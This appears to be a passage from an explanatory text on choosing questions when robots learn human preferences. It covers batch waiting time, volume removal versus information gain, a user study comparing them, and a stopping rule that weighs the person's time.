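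Batching reduces interruptions but can create waiting time. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven graduate students labelled sentences in batches of 50, and the system took about three minutes to choose each new batch. If the students had to wait, this added 3.6 seconds per sentence. They could use the wait as a rest break, and a modern computer may need less time, but the delay per answer can be calculated the same way whenever a model has to retrain between batches. A larger batch spreads the wait over more answers, although the later questions are then chosen using an older version of the model.

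A system can also choose questions that are easier to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person would like it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. A rule that only tries to eliminate as many possibilities as it can may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which are hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that one popular rule of this kind, volume removal, even gives its highest score to a pair of identical movements. They instead maximise expected information gain, which favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict but the person knows.

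Fifteen people tested both rules, information gain and volume removal, in simulations, and 12 tested them by teaching a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Information gain needs no more computation than volume removal, but its performance depends on how accurately it models what people find easy.

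A question that is easy to answer can still mislead the teacher about what the robot has learned. In the user studies for *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), participants taught a robot arm by answering its questions, then judged what it had learned and whether it was ready for use. If people will decide when to stop training, the builder also needs to test how well they can make these judgments.

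Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's time from each question's information gain and stop asking when every question scores below zero. This shortens the session without requiring the person to judge the robot's progress. The builder must decide how many seconds of the person's time one unit of information is worth, and the claimed saving depends on that choice.
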